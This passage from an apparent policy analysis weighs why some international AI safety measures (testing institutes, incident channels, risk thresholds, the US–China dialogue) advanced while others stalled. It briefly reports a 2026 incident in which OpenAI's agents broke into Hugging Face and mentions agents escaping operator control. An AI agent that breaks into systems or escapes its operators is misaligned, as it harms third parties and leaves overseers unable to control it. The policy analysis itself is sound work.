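A frontier developer in the EU already faces stricter duties under the AI Act than under the convention, and an American developer faces none from the convention unless the United States ratifies it. A government could still cite the convention's general duty to manage risks to human rights as a reason to act against a dangerous model. But the convention is much better suited to discriminatory software in a welfare office than to an AI agent that escapes its operators' control.

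The Loop's article doubts that UN talks will lead to a binding treaty. It compares the prospect with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The convention's record also suggests that measures take hold for reasons other than legal force, since none of the seven in use is based on a treaty.

### Six explanations

Eighteen measures are too few, and their causes too hard to separate, to prove that any one factor made the difference, but they are enough to show where an explanation fails.

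Rivalry between the United States and China, the usual first explanation, fits only part of the pattern. If it were the main obstacle, measures that need both governments would stall and measures that leave one out would move. The Lima statement and the incident channel fit, and so do the G7 code, government testing and the network, which are all in use without China. The dialogue is the only measure in use that both governments now support. But shared risk thresholds also stalled, and China had not joined that undertaking, so rivalry with Beijing can't be why 27 other countries and the EU published nothing. The incident channel is also a slightly awkward fit, because it is little more than a protocol, and Bucknall and colleagues judged protocols to be among the safer things for rivals to share.

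**Changes of government** should hurt measures that depend on a few sponsors, because a new government can drop a non-binding text without legal consequences. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. After President Trump took office in January 2025, official AI talks with China lapsed for over a year, and the United States stopped backing the Safety Report. The thresholds were due three weeks after his inauguration, and the timing probably hurt them. But his administration kept testing models and later created the incident channel with China. Britain changed its governing party in 2024 and has since changed prime minister again, to Andy Burnham, but it has kept its institute and the report's secretariat. Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

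The burden on companies explains which parts of a measure survived better than it explains which measures advanced. One would expect promises to halt development to weaken and easy disclosure to survive, which is roughly what happened to the Seoul commitments. Testing before release also stayed voluntary in the United States. Yet the Lima statement places no burden on companies and has not advanced. Governments can also impose burdens when they think the reason is good enough, as the United States has done to its chip makers through export controls.

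In the study of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much higher than the other companies, but the reason is unclear. The members include some of the richest companies in the industry, which can more easily afford to comply. They also attract more attention from journalists and officials, which could equally explain the gap.

Measures that need a number or a definition are likely to stall when scientists disagree. Shared thresholds and red lines are clear cases, and the missing definition of an "incident" may be another. The testing institutes could not agree on whether to use risk models. Scientific uncertainty makes it harder for 27 governments to settle on the same threshold, but it doesn't prevent any of them from choosing one, and some governments have set limits without waiting for consensus. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose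 model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough measure that lawmakers could adopt because it is easy to check. The NSA sets its own benchmark for hacking. Scientific disagreement also doesn't explain every stalled measure, since the pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches needs no new science and has stayed at the first stage too.

The fifth explanation, **the lack of a responsible body and a deadline**, fits the table best. Most measures with nobody in charge stalled, including the thresholds, the Lima statement and the declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Six of the seven measures in use have permanent staff at the OECD, the UN or a national institute. The seventh, the US–China dialogue, uses the arrangements already in place for the trade talks.

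Having a body responsible for the work seems to matter more than having a deadline. The ministers in Seoul meant to have proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but nobody had the job of writing them. The company frameworks are an exception, since the companies had a deadline but no common body, and 12 of 20 published a framework. Each company had its own staff and needed nobody else's consent.

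The table can't show that having a body to do the work made a measure succeed, because governments tend to create bodies for work they already want done. The body may instead be a sign of political support. Comparing the network with the thresholds partly tests the explanation, because many of the same governments endorsed both in the same week of May 2024. Institutes could take on the network's work, and it advanced, but the thresholds had no owner and stalled. However, comparing test methods is also much less contentious than deciding when a model is too dangerous.

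Events since the summer of 2026 only partly support the idea that measures stall until a serious accident prompts states to act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UN panel wrote its brief on loss of control, Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel, and leaders issued both the Call for Control, which refers to the attack, and the Paris Call. But none of the new undertakings has got past the first stage, and Libnanews notes that the Paris Call has no timetable for implementation. The Safety Report, government testing and the network all began well before any comparable accident.

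### What an older hotline had

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of a shock that produced a working measure. The US and Soviet governments had spent hours passing messages while their forces were on alert. On 20 June 1963 they signed a memorandum on a direct link, with an annex that specified the circuits and equipment. The teletype line opened on 30 August, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

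By late November 2026, nine weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on the AI channel, neither government had announced who would answer it. One reason may be that the break-in of July 2026 mainly harmed a company, whereas the 1962 missile crisis could have destroyed both leaders' countries. The 1963 hotline was also simpler to set up, because it connected two known offices and each leader would decide what was worth a message. A line for AI incidents depends on companies first noticing what their agents have done, so the governments also need a definition of an incident and a rule for reporting it.

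Beijing suspended the defence hotline between the United States and China in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In early November 2026 a new working group of their defence departments met in Washington to discuss crisis communication again. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The 2022 suspension supports their argument, since a government that treats contact as a favour may withdraw it when tension rises, which is when both sides need it.

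### Three judgments of the record

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who welcomed the Call for Control, wants states to build on existing mechanisms, Hindustan Times reports. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, found that efforts on AI and security broadened and deepened during 2025.

The sequence of events is the best evidence for this view. Participants at the Bletchley summit promised a report, a research network and government testing, and all three now exist in some form. European and Californian law later drew on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

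However, states have set up institutions to follow up on texts about information, but have mostly followed texts about restraint with further statements. The allied promise on nuclear weapons dates from 2022, and neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen conversation added a procedure to it. Anyone who expects today's measures to grow into limits on dangerous models needs a reason to think that step would resemble the easier ones.

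Another view is that the measures take the place of stronger action. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void" and called for clear prohibitions. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) called for urgent international efforts to regulate AI by law. CeSIA made a similar complaint about the Paris Call.

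Critics can point to the lapsed thresholds and the companies' retreat from their promise to stop, which show that the measures are weak. But neither is clearly a case in which a government was ready to act and settled for a declaration instead, so neither establishes that the measures displaced something stronger.

InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers of the Call for Control chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. This looks like a compromise to win support, but Stubb said that he and Støre don't take a doom-laden view of AI, so they may never have wanted either. Stubb would like the call to lead to a stronger institution, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and left its form open so that doubts about the UN would not put governments off.

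The Trump administration sees global AI rules themselves as the danger. At the November summit in Shenzhen, the president said that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He argues that rules that slow AI would delay growth and medical progress, and he distrusts bodies in which governments that build no advanced AI could outvote those that do.

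Little in the table directly supports the first of these fears. None of the 18 measures has given an international body the power to stop a company from releasing a model, so there is no record of such a body delaying benefits. The fear about where voluntary texts lead has more support. Frameworks that companies wrote for themselves became part of European law within about two years, and President Emmanuel Macron has already proposed making acceptance of the Paris Call a condition of market access. People who see these texts as a base to build on cite much the same history. They and the administration disagree mainly about whether stronger rules would be worth having, which depends a good deal on how hard alignment turns out to be.
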